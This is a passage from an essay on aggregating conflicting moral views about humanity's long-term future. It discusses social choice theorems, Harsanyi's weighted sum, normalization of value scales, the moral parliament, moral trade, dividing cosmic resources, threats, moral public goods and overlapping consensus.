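Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, which here would give three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, fails the fifth. In our example each future gets six points. If the hedonists came to think that W was worse than C, C would have seven points and would beat T, which would still have six, although nobody had changed their mind about C and T. The Borda count also lets people gain by lying about their rankings.

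Arrow's method uses only rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone prefers one future to another. Arrow thought information about strength was useless for this purpose because "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare strengths between people. If we can, many methods become available, such as adding up everyone's scores.

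Some solutions do not need such comparisons. People could grade futures in a shared language, with words like "excellent" and "poor", and rank them by their median grade. If our three groups used their shares of potential value as grades, C would win with a median of 99%, against 0.001% for W and zero for T. But 99% would have to mean the same thing to everyone. If people have very different standards for awarding a grade, their grades provide no more information than their rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

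Another solution works if people's disagreements follow a simple pattern. Suppose that everyone has an ideal size for a happy civilisation and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people never produces a cycle and ranks the median person's ideal first. If the participants who named an ideal size in Caviola and colleagues' experiment had preferences like these, their median answer of 1.5 million would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern. Our three groups disagree about too many things at once for this solution to work, because no way of arranging C, T and W in a line makes all three groups' preferences fit the pattern.

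### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that, under three assumptions, a combined ranking that covers gambles as well as certain outcomes must order options by a weighted sum of everyone's scores. The first two assumptions are that each person's ranking of gambles meets the conditions of expected utility theory and that the combined ranking does too. The third, ex-ante Pareto, is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

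Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example about dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana scores 1 and a coconut scores 0. On the combined scale, giving each of them a banana scores 1 and giving each a coconut scores 0. We want to find x, the combined score of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

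1. Consider a coin toss that gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry on heads, and both of them coconuts on tails. Compare it with a toss that gives only Ann her fruit on heads, only Bob his on tails, and the other person a coconut.
2. Each person has a 50% chance of their fruit and a 50% chance of a coconut in both cases. By ex-ante Pareto, the two tosses are equally good.
3. So x must equal the score for giving only Ann her fruit plus the score for giving only Bob his.
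4. If an apple scores 0.6 for Ann, it is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob has a coconut either way, so the combined ranking has to agree with Ann. Giving her the apple is worth 0.6 × w, where w is the combined score when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut.
5. If a strawberry scores 0.5 for Bob, the same reasoning gives 0.5 × v, where v is the combined score when Bob gets a banana and Ann a coconut. So x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

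We can use the same formula for ethical views if we replace "better for Ann" with "better by Ann's ethical view". To get the combined value of a future, we multiply its share of potential value on each view by that view's weight and add up the results.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights satisfy all its assumptions, and so do weights of 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob. Requiring equal weights would not alone settle the matter, because the weights depend on the scales. If the top of Ann's scale were a mango that she liked twice as much as a banana, her scores would halve, and her weight would have to double to keep the ranking the same. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* (2018) describes this dependence as one of Sen's main objections to using the theorem to support utilitarianism.

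Sen and John Weymark also objected that scores derived from preferences between gambles might not measure wellbeing, in which case adding them up is not utilitarianism. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning independent of such scores. Even if she is right, the question of how to weight the scores against each other remains open.

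Peter Diamond raised a different worry in 1967, about fairness. Suppose two groups have equal weight and each group's favourite future is worthless to the other. The weighted sum ranks a coin toss between the two futures no higher than choosing one of them outright, although the coin toss seems fairer. People who agree with Diamond think the combined ranking need not meet the independence condition of expected utility theory, and Harsanyi's proof fails without that condition.

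### When people disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's sum also fails when people assign different probabilities to the same events. Suppose humanity can either keep a modest civilisation, which a total hedonist and a holder of the bounded view both score at 60%, or begin an irreversible expansion that will end in either T or C. The hedonist is 90% sure it will end in T, and the other person is 90% sure it will end in C. Each expects a share of about 90% from expansion, so both prefer it, and ex-ante Pareto requires the combined ranking to place it higher too.

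But T scores 100% on one view and 0% on the other, and C scores almost the reverse. With equal weights, each is worth about 50% on the combined scale, so expansion is worth about 50% whatever probability we use. The modest civilisation is worth 60%. The weighted sum therefore ranks expansion below the modest civilisation, even though everyone prefers expansion.

We could avoid the conflict in this case by giving the hedonist nearly all the weight and adopting the hedonist's probabilities. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) proves more generally that when people differ in both values and probabilities, the only rules that satisfy weak Pareto make one person a dictator, and no rule satisfies the strong version that Harsanyi's argument uses. The proof relies on technical assumptions, and there are some exceptions when they fail.

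Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, blames the Pareto principle. The hedonist and the holder of the bounded view want to expand for opposite reasons, and at least one of them is badly wrong about where expansion will lead. Mongin calls such agreement "spurious" and sees no reason for anyone else to defer to it, even if both people are perfectly rational. We could apply the Pareto principle only where people agree about the probabilities, which would let us use a weighted sum again. But *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people may agree about a probability only because each lacks information the other has.

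This is mainly a problem for ranking policies. A full description of C leaves nothing uncertain, and the gambles used to measure how much someone likes C have stated odds. So people who disagree about where expansion will lead could still agree on a combined value for C, even if they had no acceptable way to combine their rankings of the policies that might bring it about.

### Choosing a common scale

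Once we accept a weighted sum, much depends on how we put different views on one scale. Suppose four other futures are feasible, and two views score them as follows.

| View | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| View 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the next table, we divide each view's scores by some measure of their spread and add the results, and D and E never rank first.

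| Divide each view's scores by | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range (best minus worst) | 1.00 | 1.05 | B |
| Best minus average | 1.36 | 2.07 | B |
| Average minus worst | 3.81 | 2.19 | A |
| Standard deviation | 2.35 | 2.12 | A |

Each person's values are the same in every row, and each method applies the same rule to both views. Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both used alternatives like these to argue that dividing by the range is arbitrary.

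MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend dividing each view's scores by their standard deviation, which gives every view the same variance. They aim to give equally credible theories equal influence. They mainly discuss one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the same mathematics applies to many people with different views.

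One of their examples shows how dividing by the range can fail to do this. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie then shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. The absolutist theory puts nearly every act at the top or the bottom of its range, so its standard deviation is unusually large for its range. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks its scores and so reduces its influence. View 2 also puts every future at the top or the bottom, which is why A does better on this method than when we divide by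 the range.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give two formal arguments for giving every theory the same variance. The first starts from the fact that a theory that scored every option the same would have no influence on any decision. We could therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. If we treat the scores as coordinates and measure straight-line distance, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we slightly increase our confidence in one theory and ask how much better our decisions become, on average, by that theory's standards. Under certain assumptions about our ignorance, the improvement is the same for every theory only if every theory has the same variance.

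They concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure. If we measure distance by the largest single gap, the first argument supports dividing by the range instead. *Bayesian social aggregation* mentions a 2021 result by Florian Brandl that also supports adding up scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Some people reject giving theories equal say, because we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and because more may be at stake according to some theories than others. This objection seems weaker when the views belong to living people who have to share a future.

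A more serious difficulty is that the standard deviation depends on how we count the options. Suppose A comes in two versions, one with a red flag and one with a blue flag, and nobody cares which. If we list them separately, the scores on View 1 have a larger standard deviation, and the winner changes to B, which scores 2.14 against 2.07 for each version of A.

Partly for this reason, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to measure variance across all the decisions a person might ever face, weighted by how likely the person would have thought each option before seeing any evidence. This also avoids the circular recommendations that can arise from rescaling the theories for every decision. But people may start with different probabilities for the options, and hardly anyone could work out the variance of an ethical view across every possible choice. In the forum post *Intertheoretic utility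 comparison*, a collaborator on the project writes that it failed in a certain sense. The post adds that any method of this kind that satisfies Pareto and avoids dictatorship must depend on irrelevant alternatives and must sometimes let people gain by lying.

These choices can determine whether a future counts as a strong utopia. In draft work, MacAskill weighed different moral views and estimated that bad things such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. At the lower end of that range, a future where 1% of people are miserable and the rest flourish could barely count as a strong utopia, but at the upper end it would not.

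### The moral parliament

The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom developed with Toby Ord and described in a 2009 blog post, is meant to combine ethical views without putting them on a common scale. Each view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, where they negotiate and vote. Bostrom designed it for one person who is unsure which view is right, and who would give each view seats in proportion to how likely it seemed. A society could instead give each view seats in proportion to how many people hold it.

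Under ordinary majority rule, a view with 51% of the seats could ignore all the others. Bostrom therefore asks the delegates to act as if each proposal's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the proposal with the most votes actually wins. Suppose one party has 60% of the seats and another has 40%, and each party's favourite future is worthless to the other. If all the delegates voted for their favourites, the larger party would expect 60% of the value of its favourite future, and the smaller party would expect 40% of the value of its own. Both would prefer a compromise that the larger party valued at 70% of its favourite and the smaller party at 50%.

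Each party uses its own scale to compare the compromise with a gamble, so neither has to compare its gains with the other's. But a different compromise might score 62% and 58%, which both parties would also prefer to the gamble, and the parliament's choice between the two compromises depends on how the delegates bargain. The parliament also selects a future without measuring how much better it is than the alternatives, so we can't use it to say whether some other future achieves 95% of the potential value.

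### Who is counted

All these methods start from a list of people or views that somebody has to choose. Yudkowsky's CEV starts from every living human and gives them equal weight, which is simple and might attract wide support. But if humanity has a long future, this list leaves out almost everyone who will live in it, because they haven't been born yet.

Adding future people to the list is difficult because who they are depends on which future we choose. If we include only those who will exist whatever we do, we add hardly anyone. If we include everyone who would exist in any feasible future, the 10²⁰ minds in T outnumber the people in C by a billion to one. If each of them counts in favour of the future that contains them, T wins easily, and we have adopted the total hedonist's ranking before considering anyone else's values.

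But T's minds have no ethical views to represent, because they feel only bliss. Most animals probably have none either, though they can certainly suffer. If the combined ranking represents only ethical views, an animal's pain matters only as much as the people on the list care about it. If we add up wellbeing instead, animals count directly, but we then need theories of what wellbeing is and how to compare populations of different sizes. People wanted a combined ranking partly because they disagreed about those theories.

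Digital minds that can copy themselves raise a further problem. Suppose that 4.8 billion people want C and 3.2 billion want T. If one supporter of T makes two billion copies of herself and each copy has a vote, T wins by 5.2 billion to 4.8 billion. We could make all the copies share a single vote, but after a few centuries of separate lives they might disagree as much as any other two billion people. We could also refuse votes to digital minds, which many people would consider unjust if the minds are conscious.

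People could vote on who should count and how to combine their views, but that vote would also need a list of voters and a method of counting. Once someone has chosen the list, the scale and the weights, every future can have a definite combined value. But the total hedonist and the holder of the bounded view would have ethical reasons to choose different ones.

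## Trade and compromise between people with different values

Even if the total hedonist and the holder of the bounded view never agree on how to weight their views, they may both rate the same future highly. Suppose that one of Future C's flourishing people uses as many resources as a million of Future T's simple, blissful minds. C's hundred billion people would then take up only 0.1% of the resources needed for T, so humanity could create all of them and still make 99.9% of T's minds. The hedonist scores this mixed future at 99.9%. It gets 99% on the bounded view, which doesn't count T's minds, and 99.9% on the view that gives misery 1,000 times the weight of happiness, because nobody in it suffers. The mixed future is therefore a strong utopia on all three views, which none of C, T and W was.

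Each person can see that they should accept the mixture just by comparing it with the likely alternatives according to their own values, so people don't need a common scale or a shared ranking.

### Trading for moral reasons

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends who make such a deal. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat, and he accepts. He gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in exchange for a small inconvenience, and she roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

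Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. His definition includes deals in which one side gains only money, as when a vegetarian pays a stranger to give up meat. The deals he calls pure, in which both sides think the result is morally better, matter most here.

People can trade even when they want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so both would prefer a deal in which they each give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can still be worthwhile if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each regards the two donations together as worth $500 to their own side. They should still trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does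 more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

A deal is an improvement only compared with what would happen without it, which Ord calls the default. He imagines two people who plan to spend an afternoon working separately on their own projects. Suppose each scores working separately at 10, joint work on their own project at 16, and joint work on the other person's project at 8. Neither will agree to simply join the other's project, but both should agree to toss a coin to choose the project, which is worth 12 on average to each. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could donate to the other's favourite charity.

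The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, and Ord suggests that people could check receipts or put money in escrow, which they would lose if they cheated. Consequentialists may find it particularly hard to win trust, because under most forms of consequentialism they should break a deal when breaking it would do more good and nobody would find out.

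Victoria also needs to know that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust. Contract law cannot provide it, because nobody can observe what Paul would have done, and even Paul may not know. Someone who thinks that animals don't matter might also start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Ord does not expect such exploitation to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse. But each offer might be worthwhile for the person who makes it, even if the general practice of paying encourages others to demand payment.

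People rarely trade this way today. Before the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states swap votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe states. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charities instead. It closed before anyone could trade, apparently because of doubts about whether it was legal.

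### Dividing the universe

A much larger deal could divide up the resources of the universe. Suppose two groups want to use resources in incompatible ways, and neither cares what the other does with its share. If each group values outcomes in proportion to the resources it controls, an equal split gives each 50% of the value it would get from controlling everything. No division can give both groups more than that, so neither gets a strong utopia.

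Now suppose that value levels off as resources grow, so that a group with a fraction r of all resources gets a value of r/(r + 0.01). Half the resources are worth about 0.98 and all of them about 0.99, so half is enough for the group to get 99% of the best feasible value.

| Number of equal groups | Each group's share if value is proportional | Each group's share if value levels off |
|---|---|---|
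| 2 | 50% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 95.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 84.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |

At most six groups can all have a strong utopia from an equal split. With a hundred groups, each gets only about half the value it could have had, even though value levels off on every view.

Unequal splits can work better than equal ones when some groups are easier to satisfy. Forethought gives the example of a society where most people think a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. The utilitarians would lose about one 20-billionth of the possible value, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. People might also trade because they prefer different places, are more or less patient, or have different attitudes to risk. For example, some people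 might accept a claim on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

If value is proportional to resources on both views, splitting the resources gives the two sides shares that add up to only 100%. To do better than this, they have to find a single use of resources that serves both. MacAskill and Moorhouse call views "resource-compatible" if this is possible. For example, a hedonist may care only about bliss while an objective list theorist cares mainly about wisdom, but they could create people who are both blissful and wise. Suppose that, for the same resources, these people have 97% as much bliss as the hedonist's ideal minds and 96% as much wisdom as the objective list theorist's. A universe full of them would be a strong utopia on both views.

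MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many unbounded views are compatible in this way, because each view probably has a very specific best use of resources. Similar views can be especially hard to combine. Two people who think worship matters most in life but worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist.

### How many people need to care

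MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if such futures are a narrow target. They assume that only a minority of people, weighted by power, reach the correct moral view and want to act on it. The minority could be as small as one in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

A group that small could do very well if its view has a low ceiling, since it would need few resources. If value has no ceiling, much more depends on the group's starting share of resources. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are ten times as common among people whose desires grow in proportion to resources as in the whole population, because few other people today have desires on a cosmic scale. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of this group. If the group's members divided the universe equally and found no use of resources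 that served several views at once, the future would be worth only about 1% by the altruists' standards, and less if the altruists disagreed with one another. Even this could be too high, since great wealth might lead many selfish people to want more and more galaxies.

Trade also requires that people who hold the relevant views have a share of power. Suppose one person in a thousand holds some view. If ten people chosen at random control the world, the chance that any of them holds it is only about 1%. If 10,000 people share control, at least one almost certainly does. Concentrated power can therefore prevent a moral trade by leaving nobody to propose it. Early lock-in can also prevent one, by fixing how people use resources before they start to bargain. A majority can also vote to ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the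 bans on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries may be an example.

The outcome also depends on when people bargain. Many people today would happily trade their claim to distant galaxies for comfort and security. Once they are so rich that more comfort adds almost nothing, they may want the galaxies too. The same bargaining procedure could therefore give a group with an unbounded view much more if it is used now than if it is used later.

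Advanced AI might remove some of these obstacles by searching for good deals and making contracts impossible to break. An unbreakable contract would ensure that Paul keeps to his diet, but the other party might still not know whether he would have changed it anyway.

### Threats

Someone who wants a better deal can also threaten to make things worse for the other side if there is no deal. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. By contrast, a person who turns down an ordinary trade is no worse off than before the offer.

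The damage from threats depends on how much bad things count relative to good things. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, making things as bad as they can, and the other 99% go to the best possible use. If bads and goods count equally, the future still has 98% of the best possible value. If bads count 100 times as much, its value is −1%, slightly worse than extinction.

Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with a conscience may refuse to make threats but still give in to other people's, and could lose most of their resources that way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, with the same resources, someone usually gains more leverage by threatening to cause harm than by threatening to withhold a benefit. They are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last. Existing laws against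 extortion do not rule out every such threat.

The next table gives their judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, assuming that nothing else prevents it.

| Type of view | If people carry out some threats | If people carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, goods and bads count together, and bads do not weigh very heavily | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
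| Value has a ceiling, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads do not weigh heavily | Unlikely, unless the same resources can serve other views | Unlikely, unless the same resources can serve other views |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the same resources can serve other views |

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. They also think we should give a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since this would use very little on a cosmic scale.

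### When people care what happens in other regions

All the successful divisions so far depend on people not minding what happens in regions that belong to others. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which different communities follow different ideals, but this does little to satisfy someone who thinks another community is committing atrocities. For example, a person who believes that eating meat is as bad as murder will not be content with her own galaxy if there are slaughterhouses in another.

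A forum exchange about the long-run future describes an extreme case in which humanity is divided into thirds. One third values liberty and thinks pleasure without it is worse than meaningless, another cares most about earning rewards, and the last wants pure bliss. Each group would fill the universe with minds that have as much as possible of its favourite good, and thinks the other groups' ideal universes would be much worse than extinction.

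To see how the groups might bargain, suppose each scores its own ideal universe at 100% and the other two groups' ideal universes at −100%, and that value is proportional to the space each kind of mind fills.

| Arrangement | Score for each group |
|---|---|
| One group takes everything | 100% for the winner, −100% for the others |
| Each group fills a third of the universe with its ideal | −33% |
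| Each group also leaves out what the others find worst | 27% |
| All three create one shared civilisation | 60% |

An equal split is worse than extinction for every group, because each gets its ideal in a third of the universe and something it hates in the other two thirds. On average, each group would do just as well by drawing lots for the whole universe. The split would be better than extinction only if each group thought the others' ideals were less than half as bad as its own was good.

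The third arrangement rests on the assumption that a group can make its region neutral to the other groups by sacrificing a fifth of the value it places on that region. In the fourth, free people earn great happiness, and every group is assumed to score this outcome at 60%. This outcome might satisfy the group that values liberty, which objects to pleasure without freedom but not to pleasure itself. Neither arrangement is a strong utopia for anyone, but both are far better than fighting over the universe.

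Agreeing to such a deal is easier than keeping it. If one group breaks the third arrangement while the others keep to it, its score rises from 27% to 33% and theirs fall to −7%. If all three break it, they are back at −33%. In the forum exchange, one person expected the groups to compromise because they would all gain, while the other doubted that people with such different values could cooperate reliably. Both could be right, since in this example every group gains from the deal but also has a reason to break it.

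Two of the groups might also make a deal at the expense of the third. Those who want liberty and those who want bliss could fill the universe with free people who enjoy pleasures they never earned, which the third group might hate. Ord recognises that a trade can make the world worse by the standards of people outside it. He thinks this harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people with all sorts of views take part, partly because many trades also please outsiders. His argument is less reassuring when there are only three groups and any two of them hold most of the resources.

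It may also be hard to tell a trade from a threat. If the bliss group asks for payment to change a region it sincerely wanted to build, it is giving up something of value, but if it invents a plan that it knows the others will hate, it is extorting them. The others would need to know what the group would have done if nobody could pay, which is the same problem Victoria has with Paul.

### Goods that many people value a little

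Caring about what happens elsewhere can also make agreement easier. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about herself as much as about all the peasants put together. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar raises a peasant's welfare 10,000 times as much as a noble's. But a noble gives each peasant only a millionth of the weight she gives herself, so by her own values she loses 100 times as much as she gains when she donates a dollar.

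However, if a tax makes every noble pay a dollar, each one loses a dollar and the peasants gain a thousand dollars. By her own standards, each noble gains ten times as much as she loses. If the tax falls only on nobles and all the money goes to peasants, her ideal rate is 45%, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes. Both nobles and peasants prefer this to no tax, although no noble would give the money away on her own. Christiano calls redistribution in this situation a moral public good.

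Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to distant galaxies. In its example, a million people own one galaxy each. Each can fill theirs with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of flourishing, so without an agreement they all choose simulations. If they all agree to choose flourishing instead, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of flourishing, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

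The gain is so large because a million people contribute to something they all want. By comparison, when two groups with equal resources and unbounded views find a use of those resources that serves both, each can at most double its score. To gain a hundredfold this way, a hundred groups would have to find one use that all of them considered nearly perfect.

Even a thousandfold gain leaves these people far from their ideal futures, in which all million galaxies would contain simulations of themselves. For each person, the shared future is 0.1% as good as that ideal, up from 0.0001% without the agreement. But a wish for more copies of oneself may not be part of anyone's ethical view. If we count only what people think is good, and not what they want for themselves, the shared future could match everyone's ideal.

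Each person would still prefer to make simulations while the others pay for flourishing. A contract that needs everyone's signature will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of people to sign, people may hope enough others will sign without them. Someone might even alter their own mind to stop valuing flourishing, so that nobody asks them to contribute. For these reasons, Forethought favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to pay for shared goods. A government can also tax people who do not value those goods, so this solution may leave some people worse off by their own standards.

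Agreements like this might not change how people spend their resources. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If future people do the same, they will not spend more on flourishing even if it becomes a million times cheaper. And if selfish desires level off but people can't coordinate, spreading power widely may even reduce spending on shared goods, because satisfying one dictator's selfish desires takes fewer resources than satisfying a million people's.

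The largest group with a shared goal may not be the one that forms. Suppose a nationalist values benefits to her own nation 100 times as much as benefits to humanity in general. She could join a billion compatriots in funding benefits to the nation, or ten billion people in funding benefits to humanity. The global agreement would raise ten times as much money, but by her standards the national one would be ten times as good.

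## What people who disagree can aim at together

A coalition can also form around a phrase that its members understand differently. Suppose a group that includes the total hedonist and the holder of the bounded view adopts strong utopia as its goal. The hedonist takes this to mean Future T's blissful minds, while the other person takes it to mean Future C's flourishing people. They may not notice the difference for years if the group works on preventing nuclear war, which would threaten both futures, but they will notice when the group has to decide what kinds of mind to create.

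### A member with a reason to leave

A utilitarian author on the Effective Altruism Forum described three possible results of building superintelligent AI. In the first, the AI does not share our goals and humanity dies out, which the author scored at zero. In the second, which the author called "mediocre", the AI follows normal human values, and ten billion happy humans live around every star within reach. In the third, the AI uses all available energy to produce positive experiences. By the author's rough calculation, the third is at least 10¹⁵ times as good as the second.

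If the third outcome is the best feasible future, the second has a share of about 10⁻¹⁵. Raising the second outcome's chance from 50% to 60%, and lowering the chance of extinction by the same amount, adds 10⁻¹⁶ to the expected share. Raising the chance of the third outcome by one in a million adds ten billion times as much. A group member who accepted these numbers would have almost no reason to help with a plan for ordinary human flourishing, even if the plan would save billions of lives and give most other members what they wanted.

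One commenter on the argument pointed out that the second outcome is suspiciously small, since Earth alone may soon hold ten billion people without any help from superintelligence. But even if the second outcome had a million times more people, the third would still be a billion times better. Another commenter suggested that an AI could use half the reachable universe for utilitarian purposes and most of the rest for some other demanding view, leaving a few planets for people with ordinary values. By utilitarian standards, that future would be about half as good as a purely utilitarian one. The author agreed that this made the original framework wrong, because it should have considered the expected weight of utilitarianism in the AI's values, and not just the chance that utilitarianism would get all the weight.

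A third commenter compared the author's advice to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. If utilitarians work on spreading their values while everyone else works on survival, utilitarians do well. But Muslims could reason the same way and try to build an AI that enforces sharia, and if every group did this, humanity might go extinct. The table gives made-up numbers for two groups, each choosing between working on survival and working to make the future follow their own values.

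| What the groups work on | Chance of survival | Score for each group if humanity survives | Expected score for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on survival | 80% | 50% and 50% | 40% and 40% |
| First on its own values, second on survival | 60% | 90% and 10% | 54% and 6% |
| Both on their own values | 30% | 50% and 50% | 15% and 15% |

Each group does better by working toward its own values, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both do this than if neither does. One commenter thought "normal human values" were a natural goal for different groups to share. Someone replied that these values might be wrong by the standards we would all adopt if we were wiser, so a future that followed them could be an existential catastrophe. Another reader complained that nobody can align an AI with "our values" because people disagree, so the phrase refers to nothing.

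### Strong utopia as a warning

Even if a phrase gives people no guidance on what to build, it may help them remember how much they could lose. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky argues that people who never consider how good the future could be will underestimate what is at stake. They may also dismiss the whole subject of humanity's long-term direction and think only about nearer problems.

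Someone who divides futures only into survival and extinction might be content with any civilisation that had ended poverty and disease. Soares and Bensinger also distinguish strong from weak utopia, which can lead that person to ask whether such a civilisation would have missed most of what was possible. People can each ask this by their own standards, and could all conclude that humanity should not make irreversible decisions in a hurry.

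The warning has less force for someone with an easygoing view, who may think a world without poverty and disease is nearly as good as a future can be. It also cannot help a group choose between C and T, because each member will worry about losing something different.

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

The group could try to replace the phrase with a description of the future it wants. Karnofsky collected descriptions of utopia, wrote some of his own and asked several hundred people to rate them on a five-point scale. No description averaged as high as 4.

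Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopia sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because much of what we enjoy, including humour and friendship, depends on some conflict or difficulty. They sound homogeneous because describing daily life in detail means describing particular ways of living, each of which appeals to only a few people. They sound alien because any invented world lacks many things we value about our own lives and might struggle to list. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, people work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and learning. Each of these details sounds like an improvement, but the whole makes Karnofsky picture fake smiles and an ominous pressure not to complain.

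The highest-rated description of a utopia was mostly about freedom. People could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else, and everyone was rich enough to afford what they wanted. A utopia centred on government did very badly, which surprised Karnofsky because most of the respondents were on the political left. In the winning description, everyone was also happy and had close friends, so the result is not clear evidence that people value freedom most.

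Single features scored much higher than whole societies. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* average scores of 4.5 or more for "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender". One explanation is that a person who reads that nobody goes hungry can imagine the rest of the world however they like. So these scores do not show that people would agree about any world that had all three.

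People may still favour only a few broad types of utopia. Psychologists surveyed people in Australia, China, Britain and the United States and found that most participants preferred one of four types: a modern green society, a primitive one, a futuristic one or a religious one, in proportions that varied between countries. This is more agreement than we might expect across cultures, but a religious utopia and a futuristic one are very different goals.

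### Agreeing on improvements

If people favor the same improvements but different utopias, they may not need to aim at a utopia. Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can often tell which of two societies is more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like. Similarly, we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest in the world. People who campaigned against slavery did not have to agree on what a perfect world would be like, or think that abolition would create one.

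Sen doubted that people would ever agree on the ideal. He imagined three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is too poor to have any other toys, and Carla made it. Each child has a serious claim, and reasonable people will disagree about whose is strongest. But people with different principles may still agree about many other comparisons, and we can act on those. For example, suppose Future W's miserable people, who make up 1% of its population, all began to flourish. The total hedonist, the holder of the bounded view and the person who gives misery extra weight would all call that an improvement, although they would still disagree about whether W was better than C.

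This method requires very little of people, but a series of improvements may lead to the wrong place. Gerald Gaus examined this problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Suppose societies differ along a single line and people can move only one step at a time.

| Society | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of potential value | 50% | 60% | 55% | 40% | 70% | 95% |

People who start in Society 1 and accept only improvements will move to Society 2 and stay there. To reach the strong utopia in Society 6, they would first have to make things worse twice. Knowing where the highest peak is would then be useful after all.

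But Gaus argued against heading for the peak, because we know much more about societies similar to ours than about distant ones. We would be giving up a fairly certain improvement for an ideal that we might have misjudged, and this sacrifice is the tyranny in his title. He thought that people with different ideals should live together in an open society and learn from one another's searches. For the long-run future, his advice is safest if people can still leave Society 2 later.

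### Shared rules for different reasons

John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how a society can stay just and stable when its citizens hold very different religious and moral views. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens accept the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons from their own view. A believer might support freedom of religion because they think forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian might support it because persecution makes people miserable.

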